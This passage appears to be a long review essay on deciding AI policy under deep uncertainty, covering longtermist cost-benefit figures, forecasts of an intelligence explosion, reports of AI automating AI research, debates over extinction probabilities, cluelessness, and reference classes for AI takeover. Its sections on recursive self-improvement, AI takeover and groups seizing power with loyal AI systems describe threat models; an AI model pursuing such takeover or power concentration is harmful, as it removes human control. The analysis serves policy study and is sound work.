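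The estimates could be wrong by a large factor without changing the result. Even with 10^14 future people, spending on AI safety would save as many lives per dollar as bednets if $1 billion lowered the risk by only one in 400 million. But Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which bednets do better. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.001 percent and the $1 billion removed only 0.001 percent of that risk, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable but concede that the point is contentious.

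The calculation also assumes that safety work helps more often than it backfires. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to deny this, and they are probably right about the work as a whole. A particular programme could still increase the overall danger by speeding up dangerous development. Their figures also date from when the only major foundation focused on the issue spent less than $30 million a year on it, and further money usually achieves less as a field grows.

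Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Even if the next $100 does the most good in AI safety, it does not follow that a society should redirect much of its budget there.

Someone who distrusts these numbers could pay for research into better ones, or invest the money and spend it once a good opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill count both as ways of helping the far future, so they think their critics would have to show that no such opportunity exists now or will ever arise. But AI changes the argument, because waiting only makes sense if the important choices will still be open later.

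### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI systems able to replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

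That growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But suppose AI's contribution has just matched that of all human researchers, so that each supplies one unit. A year later, the humans supply 1.04 units and the AI systems 25, so the total has grown 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is fairly likely to match human researchers within a decade or two.

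Research has diminishing returns because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In a standard economic model, technology grows at a rate proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort and A is the current level of technology. Duplication makes λ less than 1, and the increasing difficulty of discoveries makes β greater than 0. Using a model of this type, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade, almost doubling every year.

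In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold each year after it matches human research effort. Over ten years this multiplies the effort by 5^10, or about 10 million, and the model then yields more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage gives the increase as ten-billion-fold, which does not match the paper's table.) In the aggressive scenario, the effort continues to grow 25-fold each year and becomes about 100 trillion times larger over the same period.

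The aggressive scenario includes a "software feedback loop", which is recursive self-improvement through better software alone. For the loop to speed up, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of this at roughly even, based on past efficiency gains in several areas of software, but the conservative scenario does not require the loop.

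Narayanan's objection that many bottlenecks lie outside the computer applies to both scenarios. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario supplies. They add that AI systems could plan experiments very carefully and replace some of them with simulations. But the 10,000-fold figure is a guess, and if some experiments cannot go faster, no amount of extra thinking will make up for them.

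MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation alone could produce a century's worth of progress, even if medicine stood still. This is true of average progress, but a government needs to know which fields speed up. The proofs of autumn 2026 showed that mathematics can advance quickly with little immediate effect on people's lives. New weapons would require factories as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect an "industrial explosion" in which robots build more robots, but think it would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first ones.

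The argument draws on precedent more than its conclusion suggests. The growth rates are extrapolated trends, and the model of research comes from the economics of past growth. The new element is the claim that AI labour can replace human labour in research. With most earlier machines, adding more machinery also required more people to work with it, and the supply of people grew slowly. If the claim about AI labour is right, the comparison with factory electrification fails on this point.

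### Choices that may not wait

The speed of change matters more because human thinking would not accelerate with it. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade while people think at their usual pace. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project takes three months from its launch to Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

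In a decade of accelerated progress, people would face several choices that are hard to reverse. If a leader could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, nobody would be left to refuse an order, and later citizens might have no way to remove the regime. Countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce indefinitely, even after both sides regret them. The first country or company to exploit resources in space could turn a short technological lead into permanent dominance. Societies would also have to decide what rights, if any, conscious digital beings should have, and large industries might soon depend on the answer.

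An obvious response is to leave these problems to people in the future, who will have far better AI advisers. If advanced AI turns out to be safe, it can help solve them, and if it seizes control, the other problems hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they think most work on nanotechnology can wait too.

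They do not accept it where the danger comes before the help. A group within a government or an AI company might seize power with only moderately advanced AI, and would then control the more capable systems that came later. Institutions also act slowly. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, and a politician elected before the acceleration may still be in office when it ends.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources that advanced AI brings over a 20 percent chance of getting everything. They could agree in advance to share, but a country that was already clearly ahead would have no reason to sign.

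These arguments justify preparing early much better than they justify strong restrictions on development. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that we would lose little from much of the preparation if the explosion never comes, and they suggest that governments agree beforehand on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. They would also welcome a slower explosion, but their proposals include starting it earlier so that the peak is less extreme, which other people who worry about AI would consider reckless.

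### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

AI's contribution to AI research makes the forecast harder to dismiss. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate that research. The most detailed figures come from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. It also reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024.

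Lines of code measure how much text enters the codebase, not whether it was worth writing, whether a shorter program would have done the same job or whether it led to a better model. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Part of the increase is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as 800 fixes in April for one type of error, which one engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Reviewing the new code has also become a bottleneck.

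Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development get smaller the more directly they measure progress. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, and Anthropic suspects that this was somewhat too high. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November finding, based on internal evidence, was that the models themselves were improving roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. These figures cover different periods and quantities, but the pattern resembles what economists found in software, where far more coding led to only somewhat more releases.

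A doubling of progress is still a large effect. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that it implies much more than a doubling of research work, because progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase. This argument applies only to the part of the acceleration that AI caused. Mowshowitz reports that METR thinks AI probably caused most of it, while Linch says almost all.

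Anthropic also tests how much of the research process its models can handle. In one test, a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The company warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was.

In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

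The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unproductive path and asked its models what to do next. Another Claude model compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

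Anthropic is reporting on itself. It decided what to measure, it holds the data, and it has a developer's usual incentive to impress investors. But it published the unflattering 20 percent result, and it says that slowing AI development would probably be good if every leading developer verifiably did the same. METR's investigation is a partial outside check, although Anthropic redacted some of the public report.

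There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Whether this acceleration will compound is much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but one doubling is not enough to tell whether the next will come faster or slower. Anthropic considers full recursive self-improvement less likely in the near term than a future in which people still set the direction of research. It adds that even full self-improvement would not immediately change how factories or governments work, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

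### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Suppose a minister can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option. But if the minister takes it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always requires such gambles when the possible prize is big enough. Under such a theory, anyone who can describe a large enough prize can override every ordinary concern. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

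They reply that the alternatives to fanaticism may be worse, and cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Someone who is certain to save a thousand people is offered a 99 percent chance of saving vastly more instead. The next offer is 99 percent of that chance of saving a vastly larger number again, and so on. Each exchange looks reasonable, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to refuse one of these exchanges, however many more people it could save. That also seems unreasonable, though some people will prefer it to fanaticism.

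*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a way to accept some long shots without accepting all of them. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Choosing the dominant option is a much less controversial rule than maximising expected value. People are very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, and if that uncertainty is wide enough, adding a small chance of an astronomical benefit can make an option dominant. On a cautious estimate, this argument supports gambles with probabilities well above one in a billion, but not one with a probability of 10^−30.

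Whether an action meets this threshold depends on who is deciding. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion programme lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is far above the threshold, but a donor who pays for $10,000 of it lowers the risk by one in ten billion, which is below it. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar distinction using an everyday example. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't generally consider it fanatical to wear a helmet.

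Defenders also point out that many estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI between 1 and 10 percent. But the expected value of a law depends on how much it changes the risk, so even a 10 percent risk is no reason to pass a law that cannot affect it. If the risk is 5 percent and a law removes a fiftieth of it, the chance of catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. Governments often act on much smaller probabilities.

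The estimates are rough. They mostly come from surveys and individual judgments made between 2008 and 2022, and in one survey, small changes in wording led to implausibly large differences in machine learning researchers' answers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that doubts about the main arguments for AI risk also weaken the case for longtermism, because many longtermists name AI as the leading threat to humanity's survival this century. If they are wrong about AI, they lose their best example of a present choice with lasting effects.

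### Caution for the sake of people alive today

A government can avoid the problem of fanaticism by leaving future generations out of its calculations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do this, even though they sympathise with longtermism. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that took it literally might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove that government from office.

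Shulman and Thornley's "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of appealing to the long term. It defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and considers a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme lowers the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, of which Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion.

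The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support mainly by saying it is a low bar. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety. On their figures, the AI spending would justify its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000, so the case for modest spending on AI safety holds even with a great deal of doubt about the risk.

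This argument does not extend as easily to strong restrictions on AI development. The $400 billion covers research, equipment and monitoring, but a government that delayed powerful AI might also delay new medicines for people who need them now. Shulman and Thornley list lost cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation. To justify a ban to present voters, a minister would have to estimate that loss and show that the ban reduced the risk enough to outweigh it.

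## The case that neither method can see far enough

Some writers doubt that anyone can estimate how much harm a ban on advanced AI would do or how much danger it would remove. They think AI is too new for precedent to help much, and that long-horizon arguments fail because the largest effects will come through events nobody can yet imagine. People who share this view still give opposite advice.

### Tyler Cowen's argument for going ahead

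The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known version of the argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and neither did the first people to burn fossil fuels on a large scale. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps helped cause Europe's wars of religion. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the printing press, but nobody in Gutenberg's time could have known that. In his view, people today are no better at predicting what AI will do over the medium or long term.

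Cowen's second step is to warn that people who argue in detail about AI's future fall for an "illusion of predictability". Destruction is easier to describe than a working society, which depends on many things fitting together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue. Cowen instead recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific future, including extinction, as a distant possibility.

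Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without any idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and an absence of radical technological change. He argues that radical change is coming whatever anyone decides, and that American dominance may be ending too. For him, the remaining question is whether society gets something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI offers cheap intelligence, help with other threats to humanity's survival, and a longer American lead over China. He concludes that society should "take the plunge" while continuing to pay for research on making AI safe.

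Cowen's conclusion depends on his claim that the world cannot stay as it is. Without that claim, ignorance would be at least as good a reason to hold back on AI as to go ahead with it. Even if great change is certain, its speed is uncertain, and a government that cannot preserve the world of 2022 might still delay a dangerous model by a year. Cowen argues against waiting because he expects that China would gain and that countries will not cooperate. Those are forecasts about medium-term politics, and his radical agnosticism should make him doubt them too.

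### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent. He therefore agreed that people would probably survive, but denied that uncertainty was a reason to think so. He could not tell what the strongest version of Cowen's case was, so he considered three possible versions.

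Cowen may have been relying on a low base rate, since hardly anything ever threatens to kill all of humanity. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Such ships have never hurt anyone, but only because none has ever come. A broader reference class would not settle the question, because past inventions and past cases of a more intelligent species replacing its predecessor suggest opposite answers.

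Cowen might instead have meant that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures and therefore has a probability of about 1 percent. The same reasoning would imply that nobody needs to fear the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium, and anyone could lower the estimated chance of an attack as far as they like by inventing more harmless stories.

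The last version is that people should give no weight to a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with early advice about the coronavirus. Nobody had studied whether the virus spread between people, so doctors told the public there was no evidence that it did.

The mistake in counting futures is easy to repeat. Suppose a minister knows nothing about how a new AI system will turn out and gives every listed outcome the same probability.

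| Outcomes on the minister's list | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Catastrophe; great benefit; small benefit; little change | 1/4 |
| AI takeover; AI-designed pandemic; AI-assisted war; no catastrophe | 3/4 |

Every row describes the same system and differs only in how the minister divided up the outcomes. The same problem arises with a measured quantity. Suppose the minister knows only that AI's time horizon doubles at some steady rate between once every 4 months and once every 12. If every number of months in that range is equally likely, the chance of a doubling time under 6 months is 2/8, or 25 percent. But the same range can be expressed as one to three doublings a year, and if every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance is 50 percent.

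Alexander's rule has the same weakness. Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, which is the first row of the table. In a later post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander adds that nobody is that ignorant about AI. People know that most technologies do not destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. This is a better answer, but it means that an estimate has to be based on what people know rather than on their ignorance.

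None of the three versions includes Cowen's claim that stasis is over. Alexander shows that unpredictability does not make extinction a remote concern, but barely addresses whether society has any alternative to going ahead. He comes closest in a closing joke that America is excellent at strangling innovation. If that is true, slowing AI may be more feasible than Cowen thinks.

### Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe mean anything

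Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody can predict whether AI will destroy humanity, but they address governments that want to base policy on probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter in 2024, they describe three ways to justify an estimate: counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable model, or relying on personal judgment.

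Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a useful reference class nor a precise model for extinction caused by AI. Car insurers, by contrast, can count past accidents, and their estimates might change by 20 percent or so if they used different data. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether people would lose control of AGI.

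Forecasters are left to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation and that few participants changed their minds. That so few did is also some evidence against Cowen's claim that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue.

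Past accuracy cannot identify whom to trust, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for overestimating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts to show with reasonable confidence which is better. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect their scores alike and roughly 100,000 forecasts each would be enough, which is still far more than anyone is likely to make.

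They also object on political grounds. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that bans the open release of models needs a better justification than a forecaster's hunch. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction would prevent, or even be sure that it would reduce the danger.

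Alexander answers that a probability describes how the possibilities balance, and that a person can state one without claiming to know much. Someone can give a 50 percent chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin they know is biased in an unknown direction. The word "unlikely" could mean 5 percent or 25 percent, and those might lead to different decisions. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus also defends using such numbers in policy.

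A government also gives some weight to the danger just by choosing. Suppose a restriction would cost $20 billion and reliably prevent a $2 trillion disaster. The restriction is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1 percent ($20 billion divided by $2 trillion). A minister who compares costs and benefits and then rejects the restriction is acting as though the chance were lower than that.

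This shows only whether the minister's estimate is above or below 1 percent, and only if the minister decides by comparing costs and benefits. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, which follows the philosopher Karl Popper, proposes choosing whichever idea best survives criticism, without assigning probabilities. But critics can say of any AI policy, including a ban, that it could end in disaster. To decide which disaster deserves more attention, they would need at least a rough idea of which is more likely.

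A rough comparison is much less precise than "3 percent by 2100", so Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably refuse to let such a figure decide a law. Their suggestion that restrictions would probably make a catastrophe more likely is harder to defend. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter when it was called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable.

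### Cluelessness

Philosophers worried about unforeseeable consequences long before anyone had to regulate advanced AI. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many actions affect which people are later born, and those people affect who is born after them, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), Lenman argues that if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, nobody can tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly. He rejects the theory because everyone can tell that Hitler did.

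Greaves, who co-wrote the argument for strong longtermism, offers a partial answer in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. The few seconds' delay affects other people's journeys and eventually which child some couple conceives. Greaves doubts that such effects fade with time, or that the good ones cancel the bad ones. If each effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, the total is on average about 80 above or below zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

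But the person has to decide before any of this happens. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These stories make no difference to which choice has the higher expected value, so the decision depends on the visible benefit. Greaves calls cases like this "simple" cluelessness.

Lenman rejects the assumption that equally supported possibilities have equal probabilities, because it leads to contradictions like those in the minister's table. Greaves replies that these contradictions show only that the assumption fails in some cases. It seems safe for the stories about the dictator, which are exact mirror images, although Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the general rule. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases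 fails, which would make even the old lady's case troubling. Against that, the MIT notes point out that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake.

"Complex" cluelessness arises when a person has real reasons to expect large long-run effects, both good and bad, and no clear way to compare them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets. Saving children from malaria changes the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding might also weaken a government's incentive to provide health care. These arguments rest on different kinds of evidence, so nobody can match each one with an equal and opposite argument.

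Many AI policies have this structure. Suppose a strict national law would save 1,000 lives in the near term. It would save another million if it made developers everywhere more careful, but would cause a million deaths if it drove development to careless countries. If the good result has probability p and the bad one 1 − p, the expected gain is 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (2p − 1) lives. In expectation, the law saves 1,000 lives at p = 0.5 and 201,000 at p = 0.6, but causes a net loss of 199,000 at p = 0.4.

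If the evidence supports any probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, Greaves suggests that a person may have to keep the whole range instead of picking one number. Under one rule Greaves considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better for every probability in the range. The government could then either pass or reject the law. Greaves also takes seriously the opposite view, that people should settle on one probability however they can and act on it.

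Cowen had also written about cluelessness. According to Greaves, he argued in 2006 that unforeseen effects cancel out well enough for people to judge "big" actions by their visible consequences. That argument would let him recommend AI for its visible benefits despite the uncertainty, but it would also require him to count any large visible dangers.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In Greaves's examples, the person at least knows the competing arguments. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people are unaware of many of the outcomes that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. That person might have supported spreading Christianity by force, and would probably never have thought of the enormous value of bringing the scientific revolution forward.

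Tremlett and Aldred (2026) break DiGiovanni's argument into premises in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*. An altruist who cares equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times, needs grounds to expect one action to have better consequences than another. A precise estimate or a forced best guess does not provide those grounds if the altruist's understanding of the consequences is too coarse. DiGiovanni thinks everyone's understanding of consequences across the cosmos is too coarse, and concludes that such an altruist has no reason to prefer one action to another.

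In a comment on the announcement, one critic argued that people can count unknown effects as zero. DiGiovanni answered that not knowing which way these effects point is different from knowing that they cancel out, and that learning about one should change what a person expects of the others. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that estimates work well for short-term decisions and that there is no clear point at which they stop working.

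Aldred's *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) reports that the competition received 76 essays in August but that none significantly changed the judges' minds, so nobody won the special prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

One winning essay argued that even people who cannot settle on a single probability can rule out some options and choose one that is best according to at least one reasonable set of probabilities. A judge objected that this is very weak grounds for a choice. Working for a relatively responsible AI lab might be best under one set of assumptions and terrible under another, in which case it would be better to leave the lab and campaign for a pause.

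Another proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects a person is clueless about and decide based on the rest. In practice, this might lead a government to focus on the next few decades. But the answer can depend on how people group the effects, and DiGiovanni doubts that the best-justified versions of bracketing would give much guidance.

DiGiovanni's argument weakens strong longtermism the most, because strong longtermists want to count every consequence. It is much less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley's calculation about American deaths over ten years, though that calculation could still miss something important. Relying on historical precedent doesn't prevent such omissions either, since AI may have effects that no earlier technology had.

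### Hans Jonas and the default

The philosopher Hans Jonas was about as doubtful as Cowen that people can predict the distant future, but he reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that technology increases people's power to affect the distant future faster than their ability to predict those effects. He concluded that when humanity's existence may be at stake, people should give more weight to a plausible prediction of disaster than to one of great benefits.

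Jonas had several reasons for this. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive its mistakes, while modern technology takes very large ones. Large projects also gain momentum, so people have the most freedom before a project begins. Above all, he thought that people may gamble with what is theirs but have no right to gamble with everyone else's existence. He allowed an exception for a leader who risks everything to prevent a supreme evil, but not for one who only wants to make a tolerable life better.

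Cowen could try to use that exception. He suggests that AI could help with other existential risks and wonders whether a society that turned away from greater intelligence might perish anyway. If that were likely, going ahead could be the cautious choice. Jonas's rule is clear only when one option is much less likely than the others to end in ruin. A ban on AI might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also prevent a discovery that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. To prefer the ban, Jonas would have to judge that humanity is safer without AI, which would require evidence about the present world as well as about AI.

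Ignorance alone cannot support either Cowen's case for going ahead or Jonas's case for holding back, because a halt would be as unfamiliar as the technology. The world has never stopped a general-purpose technology at this stage, and nobody can foresee everything that would follow. If ignorance were a reason to go ahead with something new, it would also be a reason to try a worldwide halt, and if it were a reason to hold back, it would also be a reason not to try one.

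Cowen avoids this by assuming that no stable state is available to preserve. Jonas assumes that there is one, and that nobody may risk it to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor start from people's freedom to develop and use AI, and ask anyone who wants to restrict it to justify doing so. Evidence can inform part of this disagreement, such as whether governments could enforce a delay and how dangerous the world would be in the meantime, but it cannot settle whether the burden of proof falls on the people who want to build AI or on those who want to stop them.

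## Which past events count as precedents for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor found no useful reference class for extinction caused by AI, while other forecasters have the opposite problem of finding dozens. An AI system that outperformed people at almost everything would be a major invention, a dangerous technology and arguably a more intelligent successor to humanity, and each class has a different record. Alexander made this point against Cowen. In *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster expects that a dozen AI researchers could suggest at least a dozen more classes, and advises consulting several instead of looking for the correct one.

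### Inventions, successors and dangerous technologies

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) uses six reference classes. It uses each one to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling, or both. Five of the classes gave a figure for extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Range | Weighted average |
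|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent or invasive species | Other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening | Human extinctions so far (none) | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Near 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Scientific estimates of the risk | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

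The remaining class is governments and companies, included because they combine many minds and can outperform any individual. Freitas-Groff used them only to estimate control. Freitas-Groff put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The estimated share of resources under AI control was between 5 and 60 percent.

These ranges are wide because Freitas-Groff had to make many judgment calls, starting with which species to count. Bostrom has compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people because people have cleverer brains. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. But other apes also use tools and have large frontal lobes, and Freitas-Groff knew of none that had wiped out another species. Counting all eight species of great ape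 lowers the average to 6 percent, and counting some 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1 percent. Freitas-Groff also quotes Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

Freitas-Groff also had to decide how to measure time. Humans took many thousands of years to drive those animals to extinction, so an AI that acted at the same speed would do almost nothing in 50 years. But if one measures time by how much computation an intelligent being performs, AI could get through the equivalent of human history in that period. Freitas-Groff gave the two assumptions equal weight.

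The method of averaging also affects the estimate. With the same evidence and weights, an arithmetic mean of the classes gives a 3.75 percent chance of extinction within 50 years, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.03 percent, a more than hundredfold difference. The geometric mean is lower because it gives very small estimates much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, but their geometric mean is 0.1 percent.

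Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that collecting them at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This is a good defence, because anyone who thinks extinction is likely has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals, and anyone who thinks the risk is negligible has to treat AI like an asteroid, which has no goals.

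The numbers are less reliable. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, and relied on intuition in giving the species comparison the most weight. The figures for control also mix very different situations. For example, one measure of government control is the share of people who are citizens of a state (99.9 percent), though few people would consider citizenship a catastrophe.

### One name for many methods

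Freitas-Groff cites Kahneman and Lovallo's evidence that the outside view improves forecasts. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use the term for many methods that this evidence does not support. Some mean a reference class with a dataset. Others mean extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several forecasts, or adding a few years to an estimate because enthusiasts tend to be hasty. Often they mean only that a prediction sounds like science fiction. The term can also refer to a general prior, such as the belief that nobody should expect to live at a uniquely important time.

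Kokotajlo uses all these methods but thinks people trust most of them because reference classes have a good reputation. Psychologists' tests of forecasts based on many similar cases do not show that a feeling of strangeness is a good guide. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of the people who say "outside view" have a reference class in mind. He lists one well-known model of AI timelines as an example of both what people call the outside view and what they call the inside view.

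Kokotajlo also rejects the common argument that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive before, since the outside view would work much better if AGI had already arrived many times. Kokotajlo proposes that people name the method they are using. If an adviser told a minister that AI is safe "on the outside view," the minister would then know whether the adviser had evidence from a count of 200 similar technologies or only an analogy to one.

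### What to count as a failed attempt

Even after choosing a class, a forecaster has to decide what counts as one case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, all values of that chance are equally likely. After n trials without a success, the probability that the next one succeeds is then 1/(n + 2), which is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

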